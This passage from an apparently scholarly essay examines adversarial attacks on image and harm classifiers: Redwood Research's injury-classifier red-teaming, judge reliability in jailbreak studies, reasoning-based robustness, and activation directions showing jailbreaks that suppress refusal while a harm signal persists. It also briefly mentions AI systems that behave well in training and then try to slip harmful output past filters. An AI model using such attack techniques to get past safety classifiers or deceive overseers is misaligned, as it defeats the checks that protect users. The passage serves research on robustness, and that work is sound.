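Neither way of approximating the manifold carries over easily to text. The generating networks already struggled with small photographs of faces, where most of the misclassified images they produced did not look realistic. Pixel values can be changed slightly, but the smallest change to a text adds or replaces a character or a word, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning. The surface through a sentence's 50 nearest neighbours does not consist of sentences. To build a generator that produces only harmful texts,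 developers would need a reliable way to tell harmful texts from harmless ones, which is what they wanted the classifier for. The boundary of realistic text is also unclear. A request in cipher may resemble nothing in the training data, but people write in cipher, and once attackers adopt a format it becomes part of the classifier's normal input.

### What people see in attacked images

People make some of the same mistakes as networks when they have to be quick. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns. Depending on the session, people classified each picture as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The attack could change pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 255. The experimenters designed it to fool ten networks at once, each with an added first layer that blurred the picture roughly as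 the eye does.

People made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones. To check whether a change of this size simply made pictures harder to see, the experimenters also added the same pattern upside down. People did better with the inverted pattern, though the difference was clear only for pets and vegetables and was borderline for spiders and snakes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog". They chose the attack's target more often than chance for all three pairs of classes.

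With unlimited time, people generally saw the original class, and Elsayed and colleagues treat that answer as correct. The mistakes people made when hurried are failures of performance in Chomsky's terms, because seeing a picture for only 63 milliseconds doesn't change a person's concept of a dog. So an attack can succeed against a system that has exactly the human concept. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may protect people who have time to use them. They also consider the possibility that people with unlimited time are just as vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody can compute from a network.

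Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, removed the time limit and asked people to guess how a machine had labelled images. They recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In the first, 200 people looked at 48 patterns that showed no object but that the image network AlexNet had labelled as things like a pinwheel or a bagel. People chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another picture, and they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't see the resemblance, they saw it in about 48% of cases.

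When people chose between the network's first- and second-ranked labels, such as bagel and pretzel, they agreed with its first more often than chance on 71% of the images. Colour alone might explain some of the earlier agreement, because an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, but it is less likely to explain this result. Other participants chose from all 48 labels and agreed with the network more often than chance on 81% of the images. Zhou and Firestone also tested handwritten digits that an attack had altered. When asked which digit the machine had mistaken each one for, people did better than chance on 73% of them.

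Zhou and Firestone explain these results by noting that people can distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, while the networks cannot express this distinction. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without appearing to be one. The network must output one of its labels, so "bagel" may mean only that the picture resembles a bagel more than anything else on the list. The output format may therefore explain some of what seems to be a strange concept. A harm classifier that can output only "harmful" or "harmless" has a similar problem with a text that merely resembles a harmful one, like the question about killing a Python process.

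Zhou and Firestone's results probably don't extend to the panda image. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even when forced to choose, but they think this tells us little about concepts. Many such changes to images are too small for the eye to detect or even for a monitor to display. A person with sharper eyes might use the same patterns. On this view, the network and the person receive different information but don't necessarily sort it by different rules.

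### Attacked images that no longer show their class

Attacks on adversarially trained networks begin to change what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained what was then the most robust CIFAR-10 network. Under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8, it classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly and misclassified the other 2,629. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of those pictures. A picture counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

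By this rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid because they no longer showed their class. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues report that these pictures clearly depict the wrong class. That shared answer counts as an error only because the label describes the picture before the attack. Without the invalid pictures, the network misclassifies 1,902 of the remaining 9,273, so its error rate drops from 26% to about 21%.

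Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would average 90.46% accuracy on the full attacked set, assuming they get every picture right that the network got right. They also project that current methods, given more data and computing power, would level off at about 90%. Matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The human figure is rough because it relies on three members of the research team. The attacks were also designed to fool a network, and people might do worse against attacks designed for them.

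Robustness has improved little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking, with ordinary networks. The most robust network classified 75.28% of attacked pictures correctly, about 15 points below the human estimate. Invalid pictures therefore account for only part of the gap between networks and people.

Robust networks are also still less accurate on unaltered pictures. That network classified 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. Much more training data has not closed this gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million pictures, most of them computer-generated, and it classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. On synthetic letters, however, Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training matched normal accuracy with about twice as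 much data, and they argued from this that robustness and accuracy need not conflict.

### Real patterns and artefacts

Knowing how people judge a picture isn't enough to decide how to interpret the invisible patterns that the network used. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects these patterns to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims differ about emeralds after t. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices. A classifier's training data similarly fit more than one rule, as with h and c in the toy classifiers.

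The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that were useful to their ancestors. Buckner accepts that this gives us some reason to trust human categories, but no reason to think that other categories will fail. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts are real and can decide whether a mating display succeeds. A network might likewise detect regularities that people miss.

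A pattern can be predictive without being a real feature of the thing observed. Buckner calls such patterns artefacts. We can use a lens flare in a photograph to locate the light source, but the flare comes from the camera and nothing in the scene has its shape. Buckner also describes a forest on a favourite cycling route where flickering sunlight reliably triggered a migraine aura. This jagged pattern in the field of vision predicted the forest but was not a feature of it.

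We can't tell from attacks alone which kind of pattern a network uses, because both kinds can help it classify ordinary pictures and both can be reversed by an attacker. Buckner recommends working out how each kind of pattern arises and checking whether very different methods also find it. We can also intervene on the pattern and see whether anything else changes. For example, medication that stopped a person's visual aura would not change the forest they were looking at.

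Li and colleagues' later results on the check with different methods are mixed. Attacks transferred well between network designs but poorly between methods of learning. Buckner had foreseen the difficulty that we don't know which choices in building a network to vary until we know which ones create artefacts.

Artefacts also make it harder to distinguish the concept reading from the implementation reading. An artefact predicts the label, which we counted as evidence for the concept reading when we compared the toy classifiers, but it comes from the machinery that processes the input.

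Freiesleben's claim that attacks would be impossible if networks had learned all and only human concepts is too strong. Elsayed and colleagues' attack worked on hurried human viewers, who had human concepts. Stevinson and colleagues' networks handled their task well and were still vulnerable when they had too few dimensions. Freiesleben's more cautious conclusion, that networks use some non-human features alongside human ones, is better supported, but by the relabelling experiment rather than by the attacks themselves.

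Freiesleben makes two further criticisms that do not depend on whether the features are human. The first is that networks may give features the wrong importance. Even if a panda's fur has a gibbon-like texture, the animal's shape should outweigh it. A network that does this resembles system C. The second is that networks ignore causes. Freiesleben cites a model that can be made to approve a loan if the applicant buys a bird. Even if people with more pets repay more often, buying a bird does not make anyone more creditworthy. Buckner's idea of intervening gives a clear answer here without relying on how people perceive the application.

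### Who decides whether an attack on text succeeded

Whether a text would help someone do damage is partly a matter of fact, but researchers can rarely wait to find out, so they rely on judgement. Judgement matters more for text than for images because an attacker may rewrite a text completely, and someone then has to decide whether the result is still harmful. Jailbreak researchers often have thousands of answers to check, so the judge is usually another language model.

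Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, showed how much the result can depend on what the judge is given. They took answers that the language model Qwen3-8B had given to a jailbreak that disguises the harmful request. Four models had helped to write the jailbreak prompts, with about 100 answers for each. The HarmBench classifier takes a description of a harmful behaviour and an answer, and decides whether the answer is an example of that behaviour. It judged the same answers twice, first with the disguised prompt as the description and then with the original request. Another judge was given only the answers. The table shows the share of answers judged harmful in each case.

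| Model that helped write the prompts | HarmBench, with disguised prompt | HarmBench, with original request | Other judge, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 61.0% |

The HarmBench figures moved by 71 to 87 percentage points although the answers stayed the same. Hong and colleagues suspect errors in both directions. When given the disguised prompt, the judge may rate the answer harmful because of harmful material in the prompt. When given the original request, it may miss a harmful answer that no longer matches the request. For their main results, they chose the judge that is given only the answer, but they had no human labels, so nobody knows which column is most accurate.

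A jailbreak's success rate can also be low for a reason unrelated to safety. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plainly worded harmful requests but to an average of 24.8% after jailbreaks rewrote them. Hong and colleagues found cases in which models answered the plain request but could not understand the rewritten one.

High agreement between an automated judge and human raters in one experiment does not reliably predict high agreement in another. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 answers. In the other five, it counted the attack as successful and the raters did not. ShieldGemma-9B, the strictest of the four judges in that comparison, rejected ten answers that the raters counted as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy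 depends heavily on the combination of attack and model. Accuracy also varies by topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models recognise explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

A guard model used as the judge can miss the attacks that matter most for the diagnosis. Suppose the target and the judge have both learned a wording cue like c. If an attack reverses the cue, both models label a harmful text harmless, and the researchers record a failed attack. If the attack instead exploits an accident like g in the target alone, the judge detects the harm and the researchers record a success. Measured success rates may therefore understate how often attacks exploit a wrong concept that several models share. Human labels would help, although Rao and colleagues' annotators agreed only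 moderately about harm in general. Annotators should agree more about a narrower concept, such as whether someone in a story gets injured, even if some injuries remain borderline.

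## Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, tried to build a classifier that would almost never miss a harmful text. It defined harm as injury to a character in a story, because most readers can tell whether a character gets hurt. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of two language models. The generator read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The classifier rejected the new sentence if it introduced an injury, and the generator then tried again.

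Redwood Research used injury as a stand-in for catastrophe. The researchers had in mind powerful future AI systems that could do irreversible damage with a single action, so being right 99% of the time would not be good enough. They hoped adversarial training would make their classifier reliable on any input. Success would have been good evidence that a network can learn a human concept of harm well enough to apply it to unfamiliar texts.

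### Harm that people can recognise but can't always check for

Ziegler and colleagues define a high-stakes task as one with a measure of average performance and a kind of catastrophic failure that the system must always avoid. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophe when they examine an output, but that examining every output costs too much. Developers might pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions after release.

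Let C(x) be 1 if an output x is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. People can work out C(x), but slowly. The classifier quickly computes a score f(x) between 0 and 1, and the system releases x only if f(x) is below a threshold t. A catastrophic failure is any released x for which C(x) = 1.

The experiment leaves out cases where people cannot tell whether an AI's action is harmful. Ziegler called that a separate half of the alignment problem in his interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Leaving these cases out makes the experiment more useful for comparing the two readings, because the human concept is available as labels.

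The labels followed a written definition. A completion was injurious if, on the most natural interpretation, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an injury already mentioned was worse than expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death counted.

Contractors labelled 166,210 snippets (a prompt with its completion) for the first version of the classifier, and about 10% were injurious. The researchers treated "Unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious. Because injuries are rare in ordinary stories, they searched for passages likely to contain them, had the generator write new endings, and had people label the results. One good sign of an injury was the word "sliced" near a word for a weapon, with no mention of food. This kind of fiction therefore does contain wording cues like c in the toy classifiers, and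 a classifier could learn to use them too.

### A very low threshold

The classifier was a small model with 304 million parameters. Classifiers normally flag a text that scores above 50%, but Ziegler and colleagues lowered the threshold as far as they could without making the stories noticeably worse. People comparing the quality of filtered and unfiltered completions preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The final threshold was 0.18%, so the classifier rejected even sentences with an estimated 1 in 500 chance of describing an injury.

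At this threshold, the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. That hardly mattered for fan fiction, because a story can continue in many ways and the generator could try up to 100 times. Ziegler agreed with Filan that such a cautious filter would probably hurt performance more on a task with few good options, like finding a winning move in Go.

Even before any adversarial training, the threshold was very effective on ordinary stories. About 2.4% of unfiltered completions introduced an injury, compared with about 0.003% of those that passed the first classifier.

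### Three rounds of attacks

In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand and watched the classifier's score as they edited. They could submit a snippet when its score fell below 5%, which produced 1,492 training examples. In the next round, GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased the contractors' snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. People labelled these too, because paraphrasing can remove the injury, and only 21% of the 12,514 examples were injurious. In the last round, contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904 examples. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the types of data collected so far.

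The contractors could write almost anything, including sentences that the generator would never produce, so most of their examples lay off the data manifold of fairly typical fan fiction. That manifold was also narrow, because the generator had trained on only the start of an alphabetical archive, where stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were overrepresented. Filan suggested that injuries in other stories might look quite different.

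Ziegler gave Filan two reasons for allowing unrealistic examples. First, another rule would have made the contractors' job harder and produced less data. Second, injury stood in for the harmful output of an AI system that might behave well in training while pursuing a different goal, and then try to get something harmful past its filter. Such a system would choose its own outputs, so its developers could not rely on those outputs being typical. The researchers therefore measured how hard it would be for a generator to get past the filter deliberately.

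### What adversarial training achieved

The table compares the first classifier with the one trained on all three kinds of attack.

| Measure | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Injurious completions after filtering | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
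| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

On ordinary stories, the differences are too small to mean anything. The few injuries that the classifiers missed in these stories were mostly ambiguous. In one, a character remarks that another didn't look so good the last time they met, which might refer to an injury, an illness or a night of drinking.

Adversarial training halved the rate at which contractors attacking the classifier found failures. But they still needed only 26 minutes on average to find one, which is very short for a system that is supposed never to fail. On ordinary stories, someone would have to read tens of thousands of accepted completions to expect to find a single injury.

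The remaining failures also seemed milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they had fooled. In the worst attack on the first classifier, a character lost a hand, while the worst on the final one only implied that a character's father had died. Judging by these samples, the final classifier had learned the central cases of injury and was failing mainly on borderline ones.

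Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so adversarial training probably removed some old weaknesses without adding many new ones. By the transfer test, this would also support the concept reading, but only weakly, because all the classifiers started from the same pretrained model and shared most of their training data.

### The failures that remained

After the paper came out, Nate Thomas of Redwood used the rewriting tool to construct a much plainer failure in about 40 minutes. In the prompt, a couple talk quietly about flowers and a garden. In the completion, a sentence states outright that the man suddenly dies a violent death, then drifts into unrelated military jargon. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, below even its cautious threshold. About a quarter of harmless snippets scored above that threshold, so the classifier rated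 them as more likely to contain an injury than this death.

Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, reported this example and another discouraging result. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier passed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites. According to the paper, 67% of that set was injurious. So even if every rewrite the classifier flagged was injurious, it missed at least 98% of the injurious ones.

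At the cautious threshold, Ziegler and colleagues found very few misses on held-out examples of the kinds used in training. Most of the rewrites must therefore have scored above 0.18% but below 50%, and the classifier rejected them only because the threshold was so low. This is good enough for a filter that is allowed to reject a quarter of harmless texts, but it is much weaker evidence about the learned concept than the low miss rate suggests.

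Redwood also withdrew its first description of the project. According to dmz, the original announcement had been too positive, and the team regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". But the team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in their own training process could explain the results.

### Why the classifier failed

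One explanation is that the model was too small to learn from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Many of these examples require understanding a story. In one, a man arranges to send a message about the weather if he wounds somebody, and a message about snow arrives in the completion. A reader who forgets the arrangement will miss the injury, but that wouldn't show that the reader has the wrong concept of injury. A small model that fails on indirect cases like this has failed to understand the story, which fits the implementation reading.

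That doesn't explain the death in the garden scene, which requires no inference. Larger models haven't removed the problem either. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested six guard models with up to 9 billion parameters on ordinary paraphrases that kept the meaning. When a model had rated a text unsafe with high confidence, a paraphrase changed the verdict in between 36% and 75% of cases, depending on the model. Confident "safe" verdicts changed less than 1% of the time. On the confidently unsafe texts, the larger model did better than the smaller one in two model families and worse in the third.

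Redwood could have tested more directly how much model size matters by training a much larger model on only the original story data and attacking it with the same tool. If that model recognised the strange rewrites without having seen any in training, ordinary labels would have been enough to teach the concept.

A different explanation is that the adversarial examples clustered at the edge of the definition. The researchers had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, and the easiest way was to make the injury doubtful. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. The test labels also mistakenly lacked an "Unsure" option, so labellers had to say yes or no to borderline cases. Ziegler told Filan that the definition had been too broad. He would have preferred to train on a broad definition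 and count failures using a narrower one, leaving a safety margin between them.

This explains why many of the measured failures are weak evidence about the classifier's concept. Redwood gave the same explanation for the failures on plain injuries, reasoning that the classifier had never trained on anything so egregious and so did not learn to catch it. But the original data contained some 16,000 injurious snippets, and the classifier almost never missed an injury in ordinary stories. The data lacked plain injuries in strange surroundings. A system with the human concept should not need separate training on those, so Redwood's explanation supports the view that the classifier learned the wrong concept.

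The third explanation, which dmz suspected, is that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from the classifier becoming more likely to flag any text with signs of the contractors' style. Many contractors had found a few simple tactics and used them repeatedly, and the researchers updated the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. Frequent updates would have stopped old tactics from working and forced the contractors to find new ones.

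If this suspicion is right, adversarial training taught the classifier another wording cue without changing its concept of injury. The time contractors needed to find failures would double either way, because the same people were using similar tactics before and after. A better test would be whether the classifier also gives higher scores to the rewrites that labellers judged harmless, as it should if it reacts to style but not if it has learned more about injury. Redwood's own researchers used different tactics and could still find clear failures, which fits the suspicion.

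None of the explanations accounts for everything. For the garden scene, the best guess is that the calm surroundings outweighed an explicit death. In ordinary fiction, a peaceful scene usually means nobody is about to get hurt, so the classifier would be relying on a pattern that predicts the label. The score alone doesn't show whether the classifier resembles system B, which has only the cue, or system C, which also detects harm.

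### Catastrophes that require competence

The team attributed these failures to limited capability, not intent. They wrote in the follow-up post that even a model "trying its best" could miss an injury because it didn't understand the scene. A bigger model would have improved the results but taught them little about alignment, which is about whether a capable system uses its abilities as people want.

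A classifier makes a mistake whether it has the wrong concept or applies the right one badly, and neither mistake involves wanting an injury to happen. Redwood's diagnosis therefore does not favour either reading.

It did change what the team wanted to study. The catastrophes that worry the researchers most require a capable AI. For example, no system would break into the data centre that runs it and feed the operators false readings by accident. The researchers therefore proposed studying tasks that a model can fail only if it is capable. In the story setting, they would count only vividly described injuries as failures and train the generator itself to avoid writing them. A weak generator would almost never write such a description by chance. Any generator that did would have to know something about how people describe injuries, so it should be able to learn to avoid them.

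The proposal gives a reason for optimism, since a system that can cause a catastrophe only through competence can avoid it by not acting. It would also make failures easier to interpret, because a model that failed would have had much of the relevant knowledge. But it doesn't help a classifier that has to judge another system's plans, because that classifier must still recognise a catastrophe it could not have planned itself. A model that can describe one injury vividly may also fail to recognise others. The team said they did not know whether the idea would work out so neatly, and they moved on to simpler tasks where a computer could check every answer.

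### GPT-3 reasons through the garden scene

In the comments on the follow-up post, Quintin Pope reported giving the garden scene to GPT-3. GPT-3 answered incorrectly when Pope asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury. When asked to go through the text step by step, it found no violence in the opening sentences and then correctly identified the death.

Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because the text came from an attack on Redwood's classifier and a different model might well classify it correctly. Thomas thought the relevant measure was how easily someone could find a failure in a given model by attacking that model with the rewriting tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also misclassified the text when asked directly, perhaps because of its pleasant opening, and was interested that the same model got it right with reasoning.

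Both have a point, because they were answering different questions. Pope's comparison changes only how GPT-3 reaches its answer, not its weights, so GPT-3 was still capable of recognising the injury when its direct answer was wrong. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, GPT-3 had the competence, but something interfered with its performance. The step-by-step answer suggests that the calm opening interfered, because GPT-3 considered each sentence separately there, which gave the opening less chance to affect the verdict on the death.

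The comparison is not direct evidence about Redwood's classifier, which was a different and far smaller model that couldn't reason in writing. It also doesn't show that GPT-3 was robust when it reasoned, since nobody had attacked it while it was doing so. Pope acknowledged that such an attack would be worth testing but might be difficult, because the rewriting tool needed a continuous score. In another comment, Sam Marks suggested getting around this by training a classifier that reads both the story and the model's written reasoning, then attacking that classifier's score.

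Pope's evidence was also limited to one text, and Pope had adjusted the wording of the request. When Pope used a more common phrase to elicit reasoning, GPT-3 often produced confused lists of questions, and in Pope's example it concluded that there was no violence. A reasoning prompt can therefore help show that a model has a concept, but failure with one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

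### Later tests of reasoning

Researchers have since attacked models trained to reason before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long two of OpenAI's reasoning models worked on each answer. On tasks with clear rules, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring planted instructions, the attacks' success rate usually fell as the models reasoned longer, in many cases towards zero. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks.

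Longer reasoning did not reliably protect against requests for harmful help. Attackers often found phrasings that the model could answer without clearly breaking the rules, and human judges frequently disagreed about the results. Zaremba and colleagues compare the safety rules to a law and the model to a judge. More time to think can make the judge more reliable but cannot make a vague law clear. They list knowledge of the rules as a separate requirement, which their experiments did not address. On this account, longer reasoning mainly improves the implementation.

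*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning adds more robustness when the components of an attacked input are closer to the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. When the experimenters weakened the attacks, extra reasoning began to help less robust models too. If this is right, reasoning can combine components that the model already recognises, but it helps little when the model fails to recognise them.

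Guard models offer a closer comparison with Redwood's classifier. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained guards with and without reasoning from the same base model and datasets, and the reasoning guards did better, especially on harder tests. Their training examples included reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so some of the improvement may come from what they learned about harm from that model. *RSafe* (2025) also reports that its reasoning guard outperformed others on the adversarial part of a standard test. But these results don't answer Thomas's question, because the attacks in a fixed test were not made for these guards.

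Reasoning also gives attackers something new to exploit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) confirmed that smaller open models become more robust when they reason longer, provided the reasoning stays hidden. When attackers could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made the models less robust.

Pope had asked how to set a cautious threshold for a model that ends its reasoning with a yes or no, and suggested counting the votes from several attempts. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, instead measured the probability that a model gave to each verdict. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to classify harm and found that reasoning improved its overall accuracy. But when it could flag at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of harmful ones with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning pushed the probabilities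 towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong. In one case, the probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned.

Chegini and colleagues found that classifiers that reason do as well as those that don't when more false alarms are acceptable, and Redwood's filter accepted a false alarm rate of about 25%. A reasoning classifier might therefore have suited the story task better than it would suit a chatbot, whose users would not tolerate so many refusals. But Redwood's low threshold worked because injuries that a higher threshold would have missed often still scored a little above zero. If a reasoning model gives a missed injury a score of almost exactly zero, lowering the threshold won't help much.

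Pope's test also assumes that the written reasoning leads to the verdict. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that this needs checking for guard models, because a guard may state a sound rationale and then give a verdict that does not follow from it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examines a related question in four open reasoning models deciding whether to comply with a request. A probe on the model's activations at the first word of its reasoning predicted whether it would eventually refuse. Given one refusal and one compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time.

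After roughly the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual response to at most 30% of the prompts, and no model both complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones with reasoning on. Ri and colleagues studied refusals, which can differ from judgements of harm, so their result does not contradict Pope's. It does mean that a model's written argument about harm may have little to do with how it reached its decision. Pope's comparison of the same model's verdicts with and without reasoning is better evidence than the argument itself.

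## Language models that register harm and comply anyway

Ri and colleagues' probe predicted whether a model would refuse a request, not whether the model had classified it as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for each separately in models' activations and found that some jailbreaks stop a model from refusing even though its activations still mark the request as harmful. If they are right, the failure in these cases is in how the model uses its classification rather than in the classification itself.

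### Directions as differences between averages

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of activations, which in Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 numbers long. To look for harmfulness in such a list, researchers usually collect some harmful requests and some harmless ones, average the activations of each group at the same layer and position, and subtract one average from the other. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, give the formula, which in words is:

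v = normalise(average of h(x) over harmful requests − average of h(x) over harmless requests)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for request x, and normalising rescales the result to length 1.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and they averaged (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). To score a new request, we multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A request at (2, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The average harmful request scores 4.8 and the average harmless one −0.2. A cut-off halfway between them, at 2.3, would classify the new request as harmful.

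Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. Adding five times the direction to the average harmless request moves it from (1, −1) to (4, 3), the harmful average. If the model then treats the harmless request as harmful, the direction affects what the model does and is not just a pattern that an observer can detect.

A direction found this way includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the harmful requests also tend to have a different sentence form, the direction includes that difference too.

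### Harmfulness at the end of the request, refusal after it

A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, with a few marker tokens after the request. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker. The model has access to the whole request at both positions.

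They collected four kinds of plainly worded request. Two were the expected cases, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones it accepted. These formed two clusters, but the clusters alone don't show whether harmfulness or refusal separates them, because every request in the first cluster was both harmful and refused. The other two kinds were the model's mistakes, harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused.

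At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model mistakenly went on to accept were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it mistakenly went on to refuse were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last marker the pattern reversed, and both kinds of mistake were closer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions and found that both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last token of the request.

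Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the last marker. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, which means they are nearly at right angles. The separation depends on the layer, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found the two directions most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28.

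Zhao and colleagues point out that the clusters might instead arise because the activations at the last marker also represent harmfulness, but at a later stage and sometimes wrongly. A model would then accept a harmful request because, by that marker, it represented the request as harmless. They designed an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Asking a steered model about harm

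Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell from refusals what each direction represents. Zhao and colleagues therefore described a user's request to the model, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual link between harm and refusal, because the model has to use a word of agreement for requests it judges harmful and a word that normally goes with refusing for the rest.

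The table gives their two examples.

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model answer that a request to make a cake could cause harm, and subtracting it makes the model answer that a request to make a bomb could not. Adding the refusal direction doesn't change the answer about the cake, but changes the answer about the bomb to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model more likely to call the bomb request harmful.

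The harmfulness direction can't just be making certain words more likely. It produces refusals when the model receives an ordinary request, and "Certainly" when the model has to answer the question about harm. Neither a push towards negative words nor a push towards agreement would explain both results, but a change in the model's judgement of harm would.

The refusal direction seems to work much like a push towards negative words such as "No". A model that says "No" to a question about harm has still answered it, so the direction may have less to do with deciding to refuse than its name suggests.

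### Successful jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues then measured jailbreak prompts along both directions. The refusal signal was low overall, but for some kinds of jailbreak the harmfulness signal stayed high. They used this finding to build a detector called Latent Guard, which labels a request by whichever cluster its activations are closer to at the request's last token.

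Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded. Its clearest advantage was on persuasion prompts, which reword a harmful request to include reasons for helping. Using Qwen2's activations, Latent Guard detected 75% of these prompts, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 detected 17.8%. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not simply flagging everything as harmful.

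In about three quarters of the cases where persuasion worked on Qwen2, the request was still grouped with harmful ones in the model's activations. This supports the view that attacks exploit the implementation, because the model represented these requests as harmful and complied anyway. The other quarter looked harmless by the same measure, so the model may have misclassified those requests.

The harmfulness signal also changed little when Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests. But they found that the harmfulness direction varies more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does. A direction averaged over several categories could therefore miss a kind of harm that was rare in the sample.

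Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, also found signals that survive successful attacks. They studied attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Attacks suppressed some heads in the early layers, while others in the middle layers kept responding. A detector that read the surviving signals in the small model Gemma-2B reached an F1 score of 0.976 on one set of attacks. Using the model's own refusals as the detector gave only 0.270.

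It is less clear that the surviving signal is about harm. Yin and colleagues traced it to particular words in the prompt. In the heads that responded more strongly under attack, the harmful request typically contributed less than 0.15 standard deviations in either direction, while the text the attacker added contributed about 1.5. These heads may be responding to how suspicious the added text looks. Researchers could check this by putting harmless requests inside the same text and measuring whether the heads respond as strongly.

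### Three attacks with different effects

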